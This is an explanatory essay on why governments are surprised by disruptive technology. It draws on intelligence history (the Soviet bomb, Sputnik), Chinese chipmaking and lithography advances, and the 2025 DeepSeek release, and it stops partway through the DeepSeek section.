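# Early warning of disruptive technology: why governments are surprised and how techno-economic intelligence might help

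## What technology warning is and what counts as a surprise

India's nuclear weapons tests in 1998 surprised governments around the world. India was the sixth country to demonstrate such weapons publicly, according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), a paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin from Stanford's Hoover Institution. The physics was long established, but other governments had no warning that India was about to test.

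Technology warning means telling decision makers, in time to act, that a new technical capability may appear, spread or find a use that affects them. In the United States this work falls mainly to the intelligence community, eighteen agencies that range from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to small offices inside the State and Treasury departments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates their work. By the early 2000s the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, had a Technology Warning Division. *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a National Research Council study that the agency commissioned, describes the division's task as giving the "earliest possible warning" of developments that could undermine American military preeminence.

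### How warning differs from forecasting and from warning of attack

Forecasting is only part of technology warning, though people often mistake it for the whole. A forecaster estimates how likely a development is or when it will come. Someone giving a warning must also explain whom the development concerns, what it would change for them and how long they have left to respond (the lead time). An accurate forecast does not serve as a warning if it sits in a journal that no official reads. A warning can be worth giving even when the development has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, if the damage would be large and preparations would be slow.

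Warnings are also harder to score. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, repeats an old paradox of the field that successful warnings tend to look like false alarms afterwards, because the recipients had time to prevent the danger. It is therefore difficult to tell from outside whether a warning office with a poor record of predictions did its job well or was just wrong a lot.

A list of important technologies is not a warning either. The National Research Council committee thought it fairly easy to list technologies with military significance, far harder to identify those that would be decisive in an enemy's hands, and harder still to imagine what an adversary might build by combining several. The lists it looked at were similar, and nearly all included information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology. One, from a panel the CIA sponsored in 2001, put alternative energy in the bottom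 tier, among technologies likely to stay just short of steady adoption unless an unforeseen market or government assistance came along. That caveat turned out to matter more than the ranking, since Langan Riekhof and Lin now count China's mass production of electric vehicles and renewable energy among the developments that are changing geopolitics.

Intelligence agencies developed their warning habits around military attack rather than technology. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) traces how American officials in the Cold War came to equate warning with notice of a Soviet nuclear strike. Strategic warning came before an attack began, ideally while the enemy was still preparing, and tactical warning came after it began, at any time until the weapon reached its target. A 1979 directive made intelligence agencies responsible only for strategic warning. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in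 warning as a US government analyst from 1949 to 1980, saw that the duty to warn could extend to almost any development anywhere. Her textbook *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), which began as a classified document in the 1970s, therefore limited the term mostly to military action by hostile states and to conflicts that might draw them in.

That model doesn't suit technology well. An attack has a date, somebody orders it, and troops or missiles have to move first, whereas a technical capability usually develops over years in laboratories and factories, with no definite start. The useful responses (a research programme, new export rules, a change of encryption across a whole government) also take years. Later writers extended strategic warning to periods such as six months to two years, Proctor notes, but even two years is a short time to retool an industry.

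### The four links: collection, analysis, delivery and decision

Collection is the gathering of evidence. Some of this evidence is secret, such as agents' reports and intercepted communications. Much of it is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on information anyone can read or buy, such as scientific papers, patents, company accounts and commercial satellite images. Under the definition in US law, OSINT must also answer a specific intelligence requirement and reach the right audience in time, so downloaded patents alone do not qualify.

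Analysts then judge from the evidence whether the capability is real, who could use it, how soon, and which plans it would upset. Analysis that combines secret and open information is called all-source analysis. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo accepted that collection matters but thought it crucial how people interpret and use the evidence.

Delivery means getting the judgement to somebody who can act on it. Grabo held that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, who must recognise it as a warning. By that standard, a sentence on page nineteen of a long assessment would not count. The message may also have to pass through many offices, any of which can delay it. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning, as saying that "warning that comes too late is not warning."

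Someone with authority decides whether and how to respond. This step can fail even when the other three succeed. Grabo describes a meeting at which someone recalled that analysts had correctly forecast both North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an Army War College article, cites work by Douglas Borer and two colleagues on Korea, the 1968 Tet offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In all three cases, intelligence agencies gave unambiguous warning, but leaders who were pursuing other policies largely failed to recognise it. The political scientist Richard Betts called this surprise despite warning.

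Leaders can have good reasons to hesitate after a warning. Ikani recounts that Israeli leaders were warned before the 1973 war, but mobilising would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. To make the term "intelligence failure" more precise, Ikani grades analysis, communication and political reception separately, each on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. By this method, the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine counts as a success in Washington, even though it did not stop the invasion or convince the French and German governments. Separate grades are useful because each fault needs a different repair. Collecting more satellite images, for example, doesn't help if nobody reads the reports. But the method requires a record of who knew what and when, which outsiders rarely have for secret warnings about technology.

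### Six types of strategic technological surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin use the term strategic technological surprise only for developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and therefore require a major response. The development must surprise a decision maker responsible for the matter. Specialists may already have known about it, as they believe most AI researchers did before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in 2025.

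The requirement of a major response is the weak part of the definition. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that it makes the label "somewhat discretionary", since policymakers choose how strongly to react. The same development counts as a strategic surprise if the government reacts strongly but not if it reacts mildly, so anyone who judges an agency by counting surprises is partly measuring how policymakers reacted.

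Their typology follows a technology through its life, from discovery to distant consequences.

| Type | What decision makers did not expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery that overturns accepted science | The 1982 discovery of prions, which infect without DNA or RNA, eventually forced changes in food and blood safety |
| Timing | The early arrival of something they thought possible | The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American estimates expected it |
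| Novel application | A new use for an existing technology | Fighters in Ukraine turned consumer camera drones into artillery spotters and grenade carriers |
| Fast diffusion | The speed or scale of adoption | Facebook grew in a decade from a site for college students into a source of news in many countries |
| Delayed effects | Consequences that surface much later or in another field | Asbestos had many industrial uses before researchers found that it causes cancer |
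| Combined effects | An outcome that depends on several technologies or social changes at once | The internet met personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks, and its platforms then helped to polarise societies |

Real cases can fit more than one row, as Langan Riekhof and Lin say. Some rows are also more useful than others to someone who has to issue warnings. An office can watch for the date of a rival's test or for odd purchases of drones. But presses took about fifty years after the first printed book to spread across Europe, and power structures were overturned even later, which is longer than any warning officer serves. Delayed and combined effects probably belong to regulators and long-range planners more than to intelligence agencies.

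Langan Riekhof and Lin think surprise by emergence is rare because so much science now happens in the open. They see greater danger in unplanned uses and long-term disruption. *Strategic Latency and Warning* (Davis, Gac and Nacht, 2016) reports a similar view from a panel of business and economic experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The panel gave low-tech examples: roadside bombs, the Islamic State's white Toyota pickup trucks, and the ordinary dredging with which China built islands in the South China Sea. Both papers rely on chosen examples rather than counts of cases, so this is informed opinion, but it gives agencies some reason to watch more than the research frontier.

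### Signals, noise and the search for a hostile actor

The standard account of why evidence fails to produce a warning comes from *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 book by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation. Wohlstetter uses "signal" for evidence that points to the event that is really coming and "noise" for the mass of evidence that points elsewhere. *Pearl Harbor* describes how several government agencies each held some of the signals in 1941. Some were lost among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and security rules kept the rest from being shared.

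Noise in this sense can include accurate information, since Japan did advance southward. Signals are easy to recognize mainly in hindsight. Before the event, they compete with credible evidence for other outcomes. Collecting more information can make the problem worse because it adds both signals and noise. In the foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling locates the danger in expectations, in "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

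Much of the noise in technology is hype. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that many advertised breakthroughs do not survive independent testing, while a genuine one can be hard to tell from a mistake at first. Cold fusion, for example, would have transformed energy production if it had worked. An analyst who dismissed every such report would usually be right but would eventually miss a genuine breakthrough.

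Analysts of military threats had a second way to filter out noise, which was to ask who meant harm. Traditionally, they called something a threat only when a rival had both the capability to do harm and the intention to do it. Weapons are easier to observe than plans, though neither is easy. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles, but it was surprised that Moscow dared to put them in Cuba, within range of the continental United States.

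Davis and colleagues apply that rule to technology. They count a surprise as strategic only if it arises from an adversary's intent, which excludes accidents and unintended consequences. This makes the search manageable, because an analyst who knows what an adversary wants can work back to a fairly short list of technologies that would achieve it.

Searching for hostile intent works poorly as a way to warn of civilian technology. In a comparison reproduced in the National Research Council study, the Harvard professor Ashton Carter said that Cold War defence technology came from American defence companies whose main customer was the military. In future, he expected it to come from global commercial firms for which defence was a sideline. Agencies will not find a hostile plan in the files of a firm that makes phones or drones for the world market. Davis and colleagues accept that most innovation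 is now private and that ill intent is not inherent in most of the technology. They say that warning of a specific threat is virtually impossible until the threat appears, and they advise agencies to study the entrepreneurs and investors who bring technologies to market. That comes close to admitting that a search for intent will produce warnings late. By the time a hostile user appears, the technology may already be cheap and widely available, as consumer drones were.

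Langan Riekhof and Lin drop the requirement of intent. They argue that a technology may be so transformative that its impact matters more than the actors involved, and that disruption can come without anyone intending it. But this makes nearly every product launch a candidate for warning, which is the unlimited scope that Grabo had tried to avoid. Intent remains the better filter for weapons programmes, but an agency needs a different one for civilian technology. The Hoover definition suggests starting from the assumptions behind the government's own plans and asking which developments would make them false.

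### What techno-economic intelligence adds

Finding those developments takes knowledge that military intelligence did not traditionally gather. Techno-economic intelligence is intelligence on foreign technologies, firms, investment and supply chains, including those with no direct military use. The term's present meaning comes from *Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition*, a 2022 set of proposals by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The project wanted US agencies to understand China's trade behaviour, main companies, critical supply chains and investment flows, and the technology and finance platforms it exports. One reason was China's policy of military-civil fusion, which integrates the civilian economy with the arms industry, so information about a commercial supplier may also help agencies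 understand a weapon.

Scientific and military intelligence analysts ask what a rival's system can do, how many there are and when the next one will be ready. Techno-economic analysts also ask who makes the parts, who pays, whether the product can sell at a profit and which foreign supplier could halt production. For example, the chemistry of a new battery may be public, and the important unknown may be the cost of making ten million of them.

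According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, no agency covered the whole of techno-economic intelligence in 2022. The CIA produced economic intelligence, but security concerns limited its work with outside experts. The Treasury concentrated on illicit finance, and the Commerce Department's statisticians looked mainly at the domestic economy. The project proposed a national centre for the subject and a new career track for analysts with the skills of investment bankers and consultants. It also put heavy emphasis on open-source intelligence (OSINT), citing a long-standing estimate that more than 80 percent of the information needed for intelligence, military operations and other policy work is available publicly or commercially. There is no agreed unit for measuring information, so the figure is best read as "most of it".

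Under the proposals, the new analysts would assess foreign capabilities and also forecast how other countries would react to American measures such as sanctions, and what the knock-on effects would be. Intelligence agencies usually describe rivals and leave American policy to others, and the project praises them for offering insight independent of policy. An analyst who forecasts that the president's sanctions will fail would find it harder to keep that independence.

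## Where earlier warnings broke down: the Soviet bomb, Sputnik and Chinese chips

In a post-mortem, investigators start from a surprise and try to determine whether nobody collected the warning sign, analysts misunderstood it, officials did not believe it, or officials believed it but did not act.

Anyone reviewing past warnings already knows what happened, so the usual way to guard against hindsight is to reconstruct expectations only from documents dated before the event and treat later interviews and memoirs as leads to check. Eloise Page, whose CIA unit collected scientific intelligence in the 1950s, recalled decades later that by May 1957 the agency knew everything about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, including a launch window that ended on 4 October, the day of the launch. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a history from the CIA's own journal, found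 no report that early. The first one they found is from July 1957 and gives only "September or October". That same month, the CIA's director told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to put a probability on any date. Page may have remembered papers that are still secret, but without them her account is not enough to establish that the CIA knew the exact window.

A drawback of the rule is that a warning may seem to be missing when it is only secret. Agencies choose which old documents to release, and outsiders usually have no official estimates for recent cases.

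### The Soviet bomb, August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had sent President Truman its forecast on 6 July 1948. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test came about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second.

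Later accounts of the size of this error differ more than the documents justify. A few weeks after the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the agency had not been surprised because it was out by only a "few months", according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. That is roughly true of the date he had called remotely possible, but the date he had called most probable was much later. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the bomb came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but the July 1948 memorandum they cite gives no date for the first bomb later than mid-1953, about four years after the test.

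The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts revised it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast to October 1946, when the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, analysts thought it almost certain that the Soviets could not produce one before 1951, and doubtful that they could before 1953. The agency last circulated its estimates of mid-1950 and mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

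Many of these analysts were physicists and engineers from the American bomb project. They had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible, so they used the American project's timeline to estimate Soviet progress. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942, and assumed that the Soviets would advance from there at the American pace. Assuming that a rival will do things as one's own side did is often called mirror-imaging. The estimate left out what the Soviets gained from going second. They had spies inside the American project, German scientists they had captured, and an official American account of the work, published in 1945. They also knew for certain that a bomb could work.

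The analysts also used the uranium supply to estimate Soviet progress. The United States controlled nearly all the world's known high-grade ore, containing 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of processing equipment. The CIA assumed that these controls were working and that a shortage of ore would hold the programme back.

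Good evidence of a Soviet bomb program arrived early. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other industry needed so much of it. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Analysts calculated that this could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

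In its June 1947 report, the CIA took the calcium as a sign of two large plutonium reactors, then dismissed the idea because it thought the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them. It should probably have concluded instead that its ore estimate was too low, since a government that takes 30 tons of a specialised chemical every month presumably has something to use it on. The estimate came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals of which the CIA had no direct evidence. Shipping papers from July 1947 then showed calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow, and the CIA's own tests confirmed that it was suitable. Yet the next forecast, in December, gave a later date for the Soviet bomb.

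By July 1948 the CIA had accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 but did not change its estimated date for the first one. It did have some evidence for a slow programme, having learned that in mid-1947 the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress".

The warning therefore broke down mainly in analysis. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, reached that conclusion within a month of the test and blamed uranium supply estimates based entirely on old geological information. However, the calcium story, the most damning evidence in the case, comes mostly from articles that Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, wrote in 1967 and 1973, when he already knew the outcome. Steury notes that the material behind the articles is not available.

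The CIA's analytical office also gave Soviet atomic energy little attention. It wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the subject.

### Sputnik, October 1957

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 shocked the American public, and newspapers and members of Congress accused the CIA of having missed it. The declassified record, as Ryan and Keeley set it out, looks quite different:

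- In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an aide to the CIA's director, wrote that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible". He judged Soviet and American capabilities to be about the same.
- In December 1955 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American assessment, gave 1958 as the date by which the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite.
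- In January 1956 the CIA's scientific office thought late 1956 or early 1957 possible, if Moscow put prestige first and spared no cost.
- In March 1957 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the capability within that year and added that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first.

These were mostly statements about what the Soviets could do. When the CIA reviewed its record in 1958, its reviewers were proud of the estimate but admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". That is a little harsh on the March 1957 estimate, because a reader who combined its judgements of Soviet capability and effort had most of a forecast.

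Nobody could predict the day of Sputnik's launch, partly because the evidence remained mixed. In April 1957 analysts saw preparations for a launch but could not tell whether the Soviets would launch a missile or a satellite. In July a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. On 30 September the CIA circulated a report that another Soviet scientist had told a conference in Washington the satellite was still being tested, but the Soviets launched it on the conference's last day.

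President Eisenhower had been warned well before then. His staff secretary recalled him saying he had worried about such a launch for three years or more. In May 1955 he had approved a policy paper stating that the first nation to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. His aide Nelson Rockefeller called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". A few months later the administration nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which had two stages still in development, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner.

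Eisenhower wanted a scientific satellite that would not expose military technology or delay the missile programme. He also hoped it would establish that any country was free to fly over another in space, which would help American spy satellites later. He did not think launching second would matter much. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more precise intelligence would have changed his mind, and that seems right, since the dispute was over how much a first launch mattered.

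The administration took a considered risk in accepting second place, but it did little to prepare everyone else, which is harder to defend. In a January 1958 memorandum, the CIA said it had found no record that its satellite estimate had come up in briefings to two key congressional committees, although a senior senator said that he and a few colleagues had been kept informed. Eisenhower also declined to reveal the spy-plane photographs that had reassured him about Soviet missiles.

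Sputnik also does not fit neatly within the Hoover paper's definition of strategic surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin count it as a case, but they also require that a responsible decision maker be surprised, and the president knew that the launch was likely. His planning assumption that the public would not much mind proved wrong, so the case still qualifies if surprise covers the public reaction as well as the technology. However, CIA officials had also warned him about that reaction.

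The verdict that Sputnik was an intelligence success appeared in the CIA's own journal. The agency has an obvious interest in that verdict, but the dated estimates support it. Herbert Scoville, who ran much of the CIA's work on the satellite, was less flattering. In a 1961 lecture to trainees, he called it a case in which "we guessed right, but still did not succeed". He thought firmer evidence would have made the warning more persuasive.

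### The chip in Huawei's phone, 2023

The Chinese company Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone at the end of August 2023. The published specifications did not include the power of its chip, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). The technology site nextpit found that Huawei's home page did not mention that the phone could use 5G either. Analysts at the research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. The label refers to a generation of chipmaking, and a lower number means finer circuits.

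This mattered because American export controls were supposed to keep China at least a generation behind. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon using very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. SMIC instead used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print finer patterns if the chipmaker exposes the same layer several times, though that is slower and spoils more chips.

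In *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, Bick and Potter (2026) recall that analysts in the 2010s widely dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance because they assumed China would not or could not bear the costs. Their account is plausible, but they wrote it after the event. Public sources from the time show that SMIC's 7-nanometre process was no secret. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022) that SMIC had been making a 7-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining since July 2021. The customer, MinerVa, had put a picture of it on its website that September. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* described the same chip as possibly leading to a "true 7nm process" with memory as well as logic.

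In 2022 it was still reasonable to doubt that SMIC could supply a phone company. The mining chip measured about 19 square millimetres and the phone's processor would measure 107, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect. Even so, on 12 July 2023, some seven weeks before the phone appeared, *China's Huawei poised to overcome US ban with return of 5G phones* (Kirton, 2023) reported that three research firms expected Huawei to bring back 5G phones that year with chips from SMIC. One of them estimated that fewer than half of the chips would be usable, which would limit shipments to between 2 and 4 million phones. But *Huawei planning on using SMIC to fab 7nm ICs this year* (Manners, 2023) relayed a Nikkei report that the phones would not reach the market until 2024.

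The evidence was public, and some people had read it correctly. If officials were surprised, the most likely reason is that the evidence either never reached them or did not persuade them. Public documents do not show which, because they do not record what the agencies had told the White House.

### The lithography prototype, 2025

The EUV machine was a different problem, because its builders hid it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated extreme ultraviolet light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Analysts had thought China would need about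 a decade to match the West on chips. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, but by Reuters' account the prototype already existed.

The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They described recruits who worked under false names with matching identity cards and could not tell outsiders what they were building or even that they were there. Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Networks of intermediary companies sometimes disguised who was buying parts.

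A good deal around the project was visible all the same:

- A Chinese research team led by ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in eighteen months.
- A state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025.
- Auction listings showed older ASML equipment for sale in China.
- Official documents set out signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for chip experts who came from abroad.

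An outside analyst could have inferred from all this that China was putting large sums into EUV and had hired people who understood it, but not that a machine was running. The public learned that most of a year later, from insiders who talked to a reporter and might never have done so. What intelligence agencies knew is not public. Outsiders can infer even less about firms that publish nothing. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, 2026) identified the maker of China's new DUV machines as Aishengna, a state-owned company with about $1 billion in registered capital and no website. Company records showed its shareholders and an address it shared with a known lithography firm, but only someone who already knew to look up the company would have found them.

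It is too early to say how wrong the old expectation was. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercial chips, and a forecaster who applies that timetable to China is repeating the method used in 1947. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has an advantage because commercial EUV already exists. The Soviets had the same kind of advantage with the bomb. But turning a laboratory light source into a machine that reliably prints thousands of wafers requires much more work, and the Chinese prototype still lacked optics as good as those ASML gets from the German firm Zeiss.

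By October 2026 the secrecy had given way to publicity. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that the Huawei executive Richard Yu had confirmed China was developing its own EUV lithography. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, then showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) put it three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. They suspected that the announcements were meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that export controls were pointless. One recalled that China had caused a stir some years earlier with an older type of lithography machine, but said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.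 An analyst who watches only public sources may therefore miss the programme while it is secret and overrate it once its developers publicise it.

### Comparing the cases

Lead time here runs from the first usable warning to the event.

| Case | Expected date | Actual date | Broken link | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest | 29 August 1949 | Not understood | None, since every CIA forecast ruled out 1949 |
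| Sputnik | By 1958, later revised to 1957 | 4 October 1957 | Not acted on | About 21 months from the 1955 estimate, 7 from the 1957 one |
| 7-nanometre phone chip | Late 2023 or 2024 in press forecasts; no official estimate is public | End of August 2023 | Probably not believed | About 13 months from the report on the mining chip, 7 weeks from the phone forecast |
| EUV prototype | About a decade to match the West | Prototype in early 2025; no report of working chips | Not collected by public monitors | None for the prototype; two to five years for working chips, if the targets hold |

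These four cases are too few to give a failure rate. They are also a biased sample, because each became well known when it surprised somebody, and few people write histories of foreign projects that arrived when expected. The table therefore cannot show which link fails most often or whether warnings usually work.

Sputnik offers a partial comparison with the Soviet bomb, since the estimates were right and reached the president. It suggests that guesswork alone does not explain the 1949 failure. The October 1946 bomb forecast came with a caution that such estimates were "at best educated guesswork", but the CIA's post-mortem on the accurate March 1957 satellite estimate found that it too rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. The cases differed in that Moscow had announced its satellite programme, and analysts brought their satellite dates forward as signs came in, whereas the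 bomb analysts had explained the signs away in 1947.

All four surprises also involve a rival who moved faster than expected, but the 2002 American estimate on Iraq shows the danger of assuming the worst. As Langan Riekhof and Lin recount, intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and had obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme. A fair test of any rule for warning would need a full run of dated estimates, including false alarms and routine successes. The CIA's 1958 review of its estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957 came closer to that than a list of famous surprises can.

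## Two AI surprises: DeepSeek in 2025 and Claude Mythos in 2026

Secrecy helped hide the Soviet bomb and the Chinese lithography prototype, but it explains much less about two later surprises in artificial intelligence. The US government was unprepared for both. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a technical report giving its model's training cost about a month before American technology shares fell in January 2025. The American company Anthropic briefed senior US officials on its model Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it in April 2026.

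DeepSeek and Anthropic make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Anthropic's are closed, so customers can use them only through services the company controls.

### What outsiders could know about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* traces the company back to 2021, when Liang began accumulating thousands of chips from Nvidia, the American firm whose processors train most advanced AI models. The timeline below draws mainly on Mok and on an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

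| Date | What became public | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Liang founded DeepSeek and said it was pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn tasks as a person does | Chinese media, which ran glowing profiles |
| Mid-2024 | DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price | ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which joined a price war |
| July 2024 | Liang explained his strategy at length to the Chinese technology site 36Kr | Readers of Chinese; the New York Times reported that month that China was closing the AI gap |
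| Autumn 2024 | DeepSeek's chatbot was online | Some Pentagon employees, who reportedly used it |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek released V3 with a technical report on its chips and training cost | AI specialists; the stock market barely reacted |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems in steps | Developers and the public, who made its app the most downloaded in many countries |
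| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, a loss of $589 billion | Everyone |

Some of these signs were much more useful than others. The Cipher Brief emphasises the 2023 profiles, which mentioned a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres, and a scheme in DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, that reimbursed AI developers for up to 250 million yuan ($34.2 million) of computing a year. An analyst who followed those leads would have had a list of companies but no particular reason to put DeepSeek at the top, because Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou and many start-ups get flattering press.

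The price war was better evidence, because much richer companies changed their behaviour in response to DeepSeek. The low price might only have meant that a hedge fund was willing to lose money, but a techno-economic analyst could have investigated that by asking what the model cost to run. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that had reported on SMIC's chip in 2022, had also published several pieces on DeepSeek's abilities. By December 2024, public information was enough to show that the company was serious, but investors took another month to act on it.

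### What was new and what the $5.6 million covered

Mok rates V3 as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 as equal to OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at about a tenth of the price. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked its fellows how DeepSeek had done it (Froman 2025, *DeepSeek*). Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist, pointed to two techniques.

One was low-level programming of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Moving data was a bottleneck, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around it. Langan Riekhof and Lin call this hardware-aware software and note that programmers had known the idea for decades. It fell out of favour because chips kept getting cheaper and faster, so careful tailoring was not worth the effort. Engineers who could not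 buy the best chips had a reason to take it up again.

The other technique was reinforcement learning without human intervention. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. People do not have to grade each attempt if a program can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and coding. Sebastian Mallaby, another of the fellows, found machine-learning scientists excited that the model had trained on AI-generated reasoning problems, because many had expected a shortage of good training material to slow progress.

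The reported cost caused more confusion than the techniques did. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks. DeepSeek calculated the cost as $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covered the final, successful training of one model, and DeepSeek stated in its technical report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Because the figure was based on rent, it also left out what DeepSeek had paid for chips and buildings. Mok estimates that DeepSeek's 10,000 older A100 chips alone would have cost close to $80 million. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the whole investment could have exceeded $1 billion, around 180 times the published figure.

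These numbers can all be right because they measure different things. The mistake was to compare $5.6 million with American companies' total spending on data centres. The figure was also for V3, but the model that made headlines was R1, and DeepSeek had not disclosed its cost at the time.

DeepSeek did upset the assumption behind American policy that the best AI needed huge numbers of the most advanced processors, so a country without them would fall behind. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the belief that better hardware is always the answer distorted outsiders' view of what China could achieve. Similarly, the CIA assumed in the 1940s that controls on uranium were holding back the Soviet bomb.

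But DeepSeek still depended on American chips. It bought H800s while the export rules of October 2022 allowed their sale, a loophole Washington closed a year later. Mok cites a report that the company acknowledged having a quarter of the computing power its rivals had. Rush Doshi, in Froman's collection, divided commentators into "downplayers", who suspected a hidden supply of better chips, and "hypers", who thought the engineering had made export controls much less effective. He thought it too early to say that the controls should be weakened. That seems right, since a model trained on chips bought through a loophole is weak evidence of how China would do with the loophole closed.

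DeepSeek may also have saved effort through distillation, which means building on the outputs of other companies' models. Michael Horowitz, another fellow, noted that it could do this with closed models such as OpenAI's. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued an advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation by China-based companies (NSA 2026). If DeepSeek did rely on distillation, some of the computing behind its cheap model was done in American data centres at someone else's expense. How much is not publicly known.

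### Why Washington was surprised

The Cipher Brief blames the intelligence community, arguing that it gave no useful warning. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed to be surprised, from which it infers that the agencies had probably not gone beyond initial research. This inference is fairly weak, because officials who say they were surprised may have received a report and not read it, or read it and not believed it. The Pentagon employees' use of the chatbot does not settle the matter either, since they could have used it without working out what it meant for export policy.

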